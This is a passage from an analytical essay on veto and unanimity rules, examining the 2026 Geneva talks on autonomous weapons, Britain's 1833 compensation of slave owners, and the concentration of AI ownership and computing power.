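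A small country's interest in the veto also depends on which default suits it. The Council's regulation on the frozen assets cites an estimate that growth in member states bordering the countries at war was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points below the EU average in 2022 and 2023. Estonia, which borders Russia, can veto a friendlier EU policy towards Moscow, but its veto cannot keep sanctions in force if Slovakia refuses to renew them.

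## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons: consensus while technology moves

The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide everything by consensus, even the agenda of a meeting, whereas the EU's governments can pass most of their laws by majority. The CCW countries have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 a clear majority wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on these weapons. Russia and the United States objected, and the conference agreed only to more talks.

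### Any one of 128 countries

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The latest protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

By practice, the CCW adopts a text only if no country objects. Even if each of the 128 countries independently had just a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 28%. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that many international bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW cannot. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and gradually became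 a requirement.

The talks on autonomous weapons had produced little by 2026. In 2018 most countries in the CCW's expert group wanted a binding instrument, but the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported that the group could agree only to keep exploring options. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the decisions of that year's review conference "missed opportunities". In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the United States and Russia had first removed several safeguards from the draft.

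The size of the majority for a treaty depends on what countries are asked to support. In October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee for the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported less support for a binding text. The legal news site Jurist describes these 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up 77% of its members, which would meet Wicksell's three-quarters threshold but not his seven-eighths.

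### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed that countries negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in 2027.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the EU's right to speak as an observer, which the EU had often used to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted any country to be able to stop them if they broke this condition. Ireland replied that this would give each country a veto over what observers say. The talks then continued informally to get around Russia's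 veto, but without the EU and the other observers, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) records how the proposal changed over the week. Løvold favours a treaty, but the successive wordings he records show what each side gave up.

| Time | What countries would do | What they would produce |
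|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", partly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
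| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

A protocol would bind the countries that joined it, whereas an instrument might only be a list of recommendations. By 2:00 on Saturday, the supporters of a treaty had given up the guarantee of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

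The final text gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. Countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, and that decision will again need consensus.

### What Russia and the United States wanted

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with countries' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it had argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate.

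Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. In a vote, the treaty's supporters would therefore have had a majority, but several of the countries with the world's strongest armed forces would have opposed them.

Russia is right that the existing laws apply. They require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains responsible for the use of force. The dispute is about whether those laws are enough. The ICRC warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will hit. A commander can hardly judge whether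 a particular attack is lawful without knowing its target.

Russia and the United States did not need a veto to avoid being bound, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Russia could have let the others adopt a protocol and then refused to join. The usual defence of unanimity, that it stops a majority from imposing burdens on an unwilling member, is therefore weaker here than in a vote on a tax. Both countries may still have feared that a protocol would damage their reputations or make their allies less willing to fight beside them. Those would be real harms, but blocking a protocol to prevent them also stops willing countries from using the CCW to make rules for themselves.

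### A step forward from what?

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A Swiss ambassador had presided over the conference. According to Jurist, the Swiss side pointed out that consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

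These judgements use different baselines. The result is a clear defeat compared with a mandate to negotiate a protocol, which most countries wanted. But it may be better than no agreement, because the expert group's old mandate ended in 2026 and the talks could have stopped.

That default helps explain why the majority gave way. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted rules feared leaving with nothing. Russia and the United States would have lost little if the talks had ended, so they could wait while their opponents made concessions, much as Slovakia could when EU sanctions were about to expire.

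It is less clear that the supporters were right to fear the default, which was no mandate. Without one, countries might have turned sooner to negotiations elsewhere. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged countries to reject a mandate that specified no outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". NPR reports, however, that negotiators considered the agreement better than nothing and a sign that UN disarmament talks could still work. That benefit will last only if the talks produce something in the next two years.

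### What changed between 2014 and 2026

Weapons that choose their own targets existed before the talks began. Some warships carried guns that could fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Israel had sold a drone that searched for radar stations and crashed into them. Both weapons had narrow tasks and targeted machines. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones in 2020 that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed someone while operating autonomously.

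Human Rights Watch (2026) cited growing reports that armies were using autonomous weapons in battle, and the ICRC called the weapons "already a reality". The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The UN and the Red Cross warn that weapons technology is developing at "record speed" and moving further ahead of regulation (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

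The evidence does not show how often machines choose human targets without approval. NPR reports that humans remained in control, though very remotely, of the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. It cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but that figure covers all kinds of drones. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. For example, observers may disagree about whether a drone is autonomous if an operator picks the target and software steers the drone for the last kilometre after jamming cuts the radio link.

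In 2014, the lack of a protocol left countries free to use autonomous weapons, but few could build them. By 2026, many could build or buy them, and there was still no protocol. The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses the term *policy drift* for cases where a policy stays the same but its effects change because circumstances do.

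Hacker was writing about American social programmes, and the US federal minimum wage is a simple example. Congress last raised it in 2009, to $7.25 an hour. By 2025, rising prices had cut what that wage could buy by about a third. People who wanted a lower minimum wage could get one over time by blocking increases, without winning a vote to cut it. A country that wants freedom to use autonomous weapons can likewise get more of it every year by blocking new rules.

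Refusing to act is a choice with consequences, like leaving the railway carriage without a smoking rule. But letting the technology develop without new rules isn't always harmful. If the United States is right that autonomy can spare civilians, waiting could save lives that would be lost under a hasty ban. Since blocking new rules will not bring back the world of 2014, anyone who defends the veto on these grounds has to defend the future that is likely without them.

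### When waiting helps one side

A *moving default* can make agreement possible and later rule it out. Suppose country A leads in autonomous weapons and country B expects to face them. Without an agreement, A gets 10 + *t* in year *t* and B gets 10 − 2*t*. A reform would give A 12 and B 9 every year. If each country considers only the current year, they respond to the reform as follows.

| Year | A and B without agreement | A and B with the reform | Who gains from the reform |
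|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 10 | 12 and 9 | Only A |
| 1 | 11 and 8 | 12 and 9 | Both |
| 2 | 12 and 6 | 12 and 9 | Only B; A is indifferent |
| 3 | 13 and 4 | 12 and 9 | Only B |
| 4 | 14 and 2 | 12 and 9 | Only B |

B refuses in year 0, both accept in year 1, and A refuses from year 3. The reform and the voting rule do not change.

If A sees the drift coming and expects the reform to last, A may refuse in year 1 as well. If it accepted, A would gain 1 in year 1 and nothing in year 2, then lose 1 in year 3 and 2 in year 4, for a net loss of 2. If the trend continues indefinitely, A will accept in year 1 only if it values each year less than half as much as the year before.

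Foresight has the opposite effect on B. B would lose 1 from the reform in year 0, but gain 1 in year 1 and 3 in year 2, so it should want the reform immediately. If both countries value each year at 60% of the year before, both will accept in year 0, but A will refuse in year 1. B's best chance therefore comes before it has suffered any harm, when the public is also hardest to persuade that a treaty is urgent.

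Side payments would keep a deal possible. The reform is worth 21 in total, while the total without agreement is 20 − *t*, so there is always a gain to share. If A and B split that gain equally, each gets 10.5 in year 0, but in year 3 A gets 15 and B gets 6. Unlike the richer party in Buchanan's two-person example, A has a better fallback each year, so it can demand more for its consent.

The example assumes that the leading country keeps gaining, which may not be true of autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that criminals and other private groups can easily buy or even build some of these weapons. If such groups start attacking the large powers, those powers could do worse each year without rules and become more willing to agree to them.

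Countries may also refuse a good agreement because they fear being stuck with it. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model negotiators whose preferences change over time and whose latest agreement stays in force until they agree on another. They prove that negotiators with very similar preferences can behave as if they disagreed sharply. If these negotiators are very patient, they may never agree to change anything.

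Suppose a rule would be worth 1 to each of two countries, C and D, this year. Next year it is equally likely to be worth 1 to both again, or to be worth −3 to C while still helping D. If C accepts the rule now, D will veto its repeal, so C expects to gain 1 this year and lose 1 next year, for a total of zero. If C waits, it can accept the rule next year only if the rule still helps C, so it expects to gain 0.5. C therefore refuses a rule that would help both countries this year.

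This model fits a treaty less well than a national law, because countries can usually withdraw from treaties. A right to withdraw would make A more willing to accept the reform in year 1, since it could leave in year 3. But if A left, B would lose its protection when B needed it most.

### Treaties without the unwilling

In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the mines. Canada then invited willing countries to agree on a ban outside the CCW. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so the United States, which wanted an exception for Korea, could not block it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and countries adopted a ban in 2008.

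More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, and its members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. But China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both this treaty and the one on cluster munitions. Russia has used both weapons widely in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty that binds only willing states can therefore change what its members do, but they may leave if a dangerous neighbour never joins.

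Such a treaty can benefit its members even if some countries stay out. Suppose that each of ten countries gains 0.5 for every country that gives up a weapon, including itself, and loses 2 by giving up its own. If eight countries join, each member gains 2 and each of the two outsiders gains 4. The treaty benefits its members if at least five join, so they can agree that it will take effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The landmine treaty required 40 ratifications. Each of the eight would still do better by leaving while the other seven stayed, so the treaty also needs members who care about their reputations or about keeping their word.

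If the two outsiders own most of the weapons, each member's restraint might be worth only 0.2 to every country, and a treaty with eight members would then leave each of them 0.4 worse off. This may be a serious problem for autonomous weapons, because several of the strongest military powers oppose binding rules. Compliance would also be harder to check than with landmines, which an inspector can count. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

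A treaty could still be useful without those powers. Members could refuse to buy or export the weapons, and a clear standard would make it harder for outsiders to claim that their practices are normal. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that progress in the CCW was unlikely, partly because of its reliance on consensus and its lack of deadlines. In November 2026 Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged countries to prepare a parallel process modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

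The CCW also contains a less drastic option. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 a country can propose a new protocol in writing. If at least 65 members agree, a conference open to all countries must be held to negotiate it. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 members had said by September 2026 that they supported moving to negotiations. If all 70 agreed to a conference, they could start negotiating without Russia's consent. But some may be unwilling to do so against the wishes of the United States, and the conference would still have to decide how to adopt a text.

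The two-year mandate makes either alternative harder to start. Countries that want binding rules can hope for a protocol in 2028, and governments reluctant to offend Washington or Moscow can tell campaigners to wait for the expert group. If the group fails to agree, supporters will have to start again elsewhere, after armies have spent two more years building the weapons and learning to rely on them.

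## Britain's compensation of slave owners: gains for all from an unjust start

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have little to offer the countries that object to one, but Britain paid the objectors when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Parliament granted slave owners £20 million, gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, and made most of those people work without pay for several more years. The settlement followed the logic of a Pareto rule because it compensated those who stood to lose. Whether the owners lost anything that was rightfully theirs depends on the baseline used to measure their losses.

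### What the Act did

The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (full text in the Irish Statute Book) took effect on 1 August 1834. On that day, enslaved people aged six or over became "apprenticed labourers". Field workers had to work for their former owners for up to 45 hours a week until August 1840, and everyone else had to serve until August 1838. Caribbean legislatures later released the field workers in 1838 as well. Apprentices received food, clothing and lodging but no wages for this work, and an owner could sell the right to it. Younger children became free at once, but a magistrate could bind a destitute child to the mother's employer until the age of 21.

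The Act divided the £20 million among nineteen colonies. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, the owners had first claimed £44 million. For each colony, commissioners multiplied the number of registered slaves by their average sale price over the eight years to 1830, then shared out the money in proportion to the results. If the commissioners found that an owner had held somebody illegally, they deducted that person's value from the owners' money, spent the deducted sum on their own expenses and gave none of it to the victim.

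Researchers at University College London have built a database of the claims. McClelland (2020), in *Legacies of British Slave-ownership, 1760-1880*, reports that about 47,000 people claimed compensation for about 670,000 enslaved people in the British Caribbean. Including Mauritius and the Cape of Good Hope, there were more than 760,000 enslaved people, so the grant averaged about £26 for each of them.

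The grant equalled about 40% of the government's annual spending, according to HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018), a reply to a member of the public. The letter is also one source of the popular claim that taxpayers finished paying for the grant in 2015. It says the government rolled the loan into later bonds and redeemed the last of them on 1 February 2015. An earlier government announcement, *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015), linked the debt to different bonds, which were due to be redeemed on 5 July 2015.

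Neither document shows how much of the loan was left by then. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) explains that between 1833 and 1927 investors could choose repayment instead of a new bond, and that the Treasury has no record of how many did. So in 2015 the government redeemed the last bonds that might have included part of the debt. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain still hasn't paid off the slavery compensation debt* argues that taxpayers are still servicing it, which is true to the extent that the government borrowed again to redeem the bonds.

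### A majority decision

Parliament decided by majority vote, and the enslaved had no vote. The House of Commons approved the grant by 286 votes to 77 in June 1833, and Hansard records a later vote of 132 to 51 in favour. Only the first majority would have met Wicksell's three-quarters threshold. Under a unanimity rule, any opponent could have blocked the grant, and any member who owned a plantation could have blocked abolition.

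The MP William Clay told the Commons that the country had no right to "the luxury of doing good at the expense of others". He thought the owners had a claim against Britain but none against the people they had enslaved. The colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, had first proposed to lend the planters £15 million and recover it from the freed people's wages. The Commons refused to tax the freed people, so the government turned the loan into a grant paid for by taxpayers.

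A Pareto improvement must not harm taxpayers either. Lord Althorp, the chancellor, pointed to petitions in which people had offered to pay whatever abolition required. Other members of Parliament replied that the petitioners had not known the price. Althorp planned to cover the interest with a tax on colonial produce such as sugar, which would also fall on poor households that had no vote. So some people may have ended up worse off even if the owners' claims were valid.

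### Two sets of accounts

Suppose an owner makes £4 a year from a woman's work after paying for her food and housing. She has worked for him for twenty years, and a buyer would pay £40 for her. Parliament pays him £25 and lets him keep her working for four more years, which earns him another £16. Taxpayers value her freedom at £25 or more.

Measured against their legal positions in 1833, the owner gives up £40 and receives £41, the woman gains her freedom, and the taxpayers get something they think is worth the money. But if each person owns themselves, the woman was never his to sell, and he owes her £80 in wages plus damages for violence and confinement. The table compares Parliament's settlement with one in which he pays this debt.

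| Reform | Who loses, counted from the law of 1833 | Who loses, counted from self-ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the owner £25 and free her after four years | Nobody | The woman, by £96, damages and four years of freedom; taxpayers, by £25 |
| Free her now and make the owner pay her £80 and damages | The owner, by £120 and the damages | Nobody |

Each reform passes the Pareto test on one baseline and fails it on the other. The test gives no way to choose between the baselines, because it only measures gains and losses from a given one. The woman's consent would not settle the matter either. She might well agree to Parliament's terms if the alternative were slavery for life, but that would only show how bad the alternative was.

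The £40 price reflects the work the owner expected to take from her, so the commissioners measured his loss by the wages he would otherwise have withheld. Owners received the most per person where slaves had sold for the most, which was usually where slave labour was most profitable. If the baseline had been that slaves owned themselves, those owners would probably have owed the most.

People at the time made the second calculation too. According to Hansard, Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, called unpaid apprenticeship "a direct robbery". He read out statements that leaders of a recent uprising in Jamaica had made before their execution. One had said, "We have worked long enough for buckra [the white man] without wages". *On the Ministerial Plan*, published in the Monthly Repository in July 1833, argued that if the nation compensated the owners, there was no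 excuse for taking a second payment from the freed people's labour. The Act took a second payment most plainly when it let apprentices buy their early release, because the money went to owners whom the public was already paying.

Modern estimates of the debt are enormous. The Conversation's *Tory MPs' historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position* (2023) cites the Brattle Report's estimate that Britain should pay £18.5 trillion, more than seven times its annual GDP. Such totals depend heavily on the assumed interest rate. Over 190 years, a debt of £80 grows to about £22,000 at 3% interest and about £850,000 at 5%. The principle of self-ownership shows that the enslaved had a claim, but it doesn't settle how much their descendants should receive today.

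### Which baseline has standing?

Wicksell wanted a just distribution of property before his rule applied, while Buchanan said that reform must start from the status quo. Later philosophers tried to say what makes a starting point legitimate.

Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they got it. They must have acquired it justly, or received it by gift or exchange from somebody entitled to it. He adds a proviso, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may claim an unowned thing if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone. For example, someone who takes over the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. By this standard, slave owners had no just title, because slavers had captured people by force and owners had kept the captives' children in slavery. Nozick wanted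 only a minimal state, but he accepted that correcting past injustices might require a larger one for a time. He gave no detailed method for correcting them, and after several generations it is hard to know who would have owned what without the injustice.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), removes from each person's starting position in a bargain whatever that person gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. In Buchanan's two-person example, A has ten units and B has two when they fight. If A would have nine and B eight when they leave each other alone, Gauthier would have them bargain from nine and eight.

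Gauthier also imagines masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves promise to go on serving. Both sides would gain, since coercion is expensive. But he argues that the freed slaves would have no reason to keep a promise they made only to escape coercion. Parliament seems to have expected a similar problem with apprenticeship, because the Act provided for up to a hundred salaried magistrates to supervise it. Gauthier's test is harder to apply to a woman born on a Jamaican plantation, who would not have existed without the slave trade. The test works better if we compare her life with one in which nobody had coerced her since birth.

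John Rawls relies less on history. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He argues that they would put equal basic liberties first and allow economic inequalities only where these benefited the worst off. People who might turn out to be slaves would not agree to slavery. Rawls notes that even serfdom can be Pareto efficient, if reforming it would make landowners worse off. In an earlier essay, *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he held that a slaveholder's gains should not count at all, even if the slaves' losses would outweigh them. But he wrote more about what a just society looks like than about who should pay for the move to one.

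In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the habit of treating existing entitlements as neutral. The title refers to a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it saw the limit as interference with a free bargain. Sunstein argues that property and contract law had already shaped the bargain, so leaving that law alone was also a choice. Slavery is an even clearer example, because owners depended on courts and soldiers to enforce their rights. The Irish MP Daniel O'Connell pointed out that a slave became free on setting foot in Britain.

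Sunstein's criticism removes the presumption in favour of the status quo but leaves open which baseline should replace it. A legal right may still deserve some weight because people relied on it. This is the best argument for Clay's view that the slave owners had a claim against Britain. Someone who buys stolen goods from a government-licensed dealer may likewise have a claim against the government, but still has to return the goods.

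None of these theories supports using the law of 1833 as the baseline for measuring gains and losses. They disagree more about what should happen afterwards. Nozick's approach would return a planter's fortune to the people he exploited or their heirs, while Rawls's would tax the rich in general to help the poor in general. This difference matters more for wealth whose origins are less clearly unjust, such as fortunes made from AI.

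### Did abolition require the payment?

Many supporters defended the grant on practical grounds. Stanley told the Commons that the colonies would resist any plan without "conciliation", and that buying their co-operation might prevent bloodshed. The Adam Smith Institute makes the same case today, calling the grant "a bribe and one well worth it". This defence does not depend on the owners deserving the money, just as a family can pay a kidnapper without owing him a ransom.

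The bribe was well designed in one respect, because no colony could receive any money until it had passed adequate laws to carry out abolition. The colonies passed such laws, and the owners did not start a war. But the grant secured the owners' compliance more than their agreement. According to Hansard, Sir Eardley Wilmot said in the July debate that about two-thirds of the West India interest still opposed the plan.

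A smaller bribe might have been enough. Within weeks, the government raised its offer from a £15 million loan to a £20 million gift, and Lord Howick, who accepted the principle of compensation, thought the owners would have settled for less. Buxton supported the grant but said that the government might get emancipation for a quarter of the price if it waited a year. By his estimate, waiting would have saved £15 million, or about £20 for each enslaved person, but he had good reason not to wait, because all of them would have remained in slavery for another year.

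Buxton also predicted that Britain would spend more than £20 million on military preparations if it refused emancipation. Revolt was a real danger, since tens of thousands of enslaved people had risen in Jamaica at the end of 1831. But that danger is a reason to free them, and it justifies paying their owners only if abolition could not have passed without compensation.

Other countries' experience shows that slavery could end without compensation, and that offering compensation did not always work. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888 without compensation or a war. In the United States in 1862, most congressmen from the slave states that had stayed in the Union rejected Abraham Lincoln's offer of federal money for gradual emancipation. British planters were in a weaker position than American ones because they relied on British troops to put down revolts. Parliament could probably have imposed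 harsher terms, though the planters' allies might have delayed the bill. Some payment plausibly brought abolition forward, but nothing in the debates shows that it had to be £20 million.

Apprenticeship is harder to defend in this way, since it delayed the freedom that the payment was meant to bring forward. Althorp argued that a sudden change would lead to bloodshed. But Antigua and Bermuda skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834 without serious disorder. Another example, cited by Buxton, was the Cape, where the government had released 30,000 Khoekhoe people from forced labour. According to a local commander, 25,000 of them had returned to work within six months.

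The need to win over the owners also doesn't explain why the freed people received nothing. Paying each of them £1 would have cost about £760,000, less than 4% of the grant, and taken nothing from the owners.

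## Ownership and power when advanced AI arrives as the starting point

Parliament compensated Britain's slave owners because it measured their losses against the property rules already in force. If property owners could veto any later change that made them worse off, they would get the same protection for whatever they held when advanced AI arrived. Most of that property has a more legitimate origin than the slave owners' did, but the protection might last far longer.

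### Who owns and controls AI in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, puts Amazon's and Google's combined stakes at more than $300 billion, which implies that Anthropic is worth over $1 trillion. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon owns 14.7% and Google 13.7%. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting the rest of its 2023 and 2024 loans to Anthropic into shares, at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. Each dollar of those loans would therefore buy 16 to 40 times as much of Anthropic as a dollar spent in the IPO.

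Control is distributed differently from ownership. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Seven people, including the chief executive Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, as Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live*. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation kept control after a restructuring in 2025. The foundation's own shares are worth about $130 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Anyone can buy shares in Meta or in Alphabet, which owns Google, but a few people hold the controlling stakes, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*.

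Computing capacity is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and that companies owned about 80% of the total. Its sample covered only a small part of the world's AI chips. Even Anthropic, a trillion-dollar developer, rents much of the computing power it uses, from suppliers that include Amazon and Google. It has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026). Other countries have some bargaining power because essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, as the philosopher William MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025).

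Most people own little or none of this. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The American figures below come from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the world figure comes from Bostrom.

| What people have | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
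| Income in the United States, before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth in the United States | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares in the United States | Well over 0.9 |
| Wealth in the world, 2022 | 0.89 |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth.

### A hundred times richer, in the same order

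Suppose a small country produces £10 billion a year, of which one resident receives 0.0001% and another receives 1%. Output then grows a hundredfold while their shares stay fixed.

| Stage | Resident with 0.0001% | Resident with 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of £10 billion | £10,000 | £100 million | 10,000 |
| Output of £100 billion | £100,000 | £1 billion | 10,000 |
| Output of £1 trillion | £1 million | £10 billion | 10,000 |
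| The same output, after a tax | £2 million | £9 billion | 4,500 |

If everyone else's share also stays fixed, each increase in output is a Pareto improvement. The ratio between the two incomes stays the same, but the gap grows from about £100 million to about £10 billion.

The last row adds a tax that takes a tenth of the richer resident's income and divides it among a thousand people like the poorer one. On its own, the tax fails a unanimity test because the richer resident would lose £1 billion. But that resident would still have ninety times as much income as before the growth, so the growth and the tax together make everyone better off.

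Whether the residents could agree on the tax in advance depends on whether the growth needs everyone's consent. If the growth will happen anyway, the richer resident expects £10 billion without an agreement and will refuse. If it needs everyone's consent, the poorer residents can demand the tax in return for agreeing to it. A veto therefore helps people with little property much more if it covers the development of AI than if it covers only later redistribution.

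The assumption that shares stay fixed is also optimistic. If the poorer resident lives on wages and machines take over the work, that income could fall to zero even as output rises sharply. This would not be a Pareto improvement, but firms don't hold a vote before replacing workers. If a unanimity rule applied to laws but not to markets, owners could impose the loss on workers and then veto a tax to compensate them.

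### Labour, capital and compounding

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. If robots could do every job, owners could keep adding machines without running into this limit, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners.

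Some owners' wealth would also grow faster than others'. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private and take money only from large investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Suppose the richer resident earns 20% a year on capital, the poorer one earns 10%, and both reinvest everything. After thirty years, the poorer resident has 17 times as much capital as before and the richer one has 237 times as much. The ratio of the richer resident's capital to the poorer one's has risen from 10,000 to about 136,000, although both became richer every year.

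The same could happen between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because they could import equipment that made their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, each country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that these predictions depend on an extreme case. Workers' share of income falls to zero only if machines can perfectly replace people at every task or if capital grows without limit. Unlimited growth requires returns to stay permanently above what savers demand plus the cost of replacing old machines, and rapid progress raises that cost by making machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead rise to perhaps 70% and stop, and warns that taxing capital on the way there would hurt workers by reducing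 investment.

This is a good objection to the prediction that wages will become irrelevant, but even if it is right, a great deal of inequality would remain. If workers' share of income fell from 65% to 30% while output grew a hundredfold, total wages would rise 46-fold and owners' income 200-fold.

The analyst Ben Thompson doubts that property law would stay stable in a world dominated by AI, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. If he is right, owning shares may matter less than Trammell and Patel suppose, but controlling the machines would matter more, and fewer people control the machines than own shares.

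### Seizers keepers

The largest fortunes may come from things that nobody owns yet. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured even a small fraction of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that whoever takes such resources first will keep them indefinitely, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". He doesn't expect governments to take the problem seriously until a few years before it becomes urgent.

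He discusses several alternatives without settling on one. Governments could ban large claims for a time, require many countries to approve each claim, or agree on limits that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. They could divide the resources equally among people, although they would have to decide whether to count future generations and digital minds. They could also own some resources collectively or leave some star systems as nature reserves.

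MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after nineteen years. Under a unanimity rule, an expiry date would matter a great deal because it would change whose consent is needed. Holders of claims in space would need everyone else's consent to renew claims that expire, just as EU governments need every vote to renew sanctions, whereas everyone else would need the holders' consent to change permanent claims.

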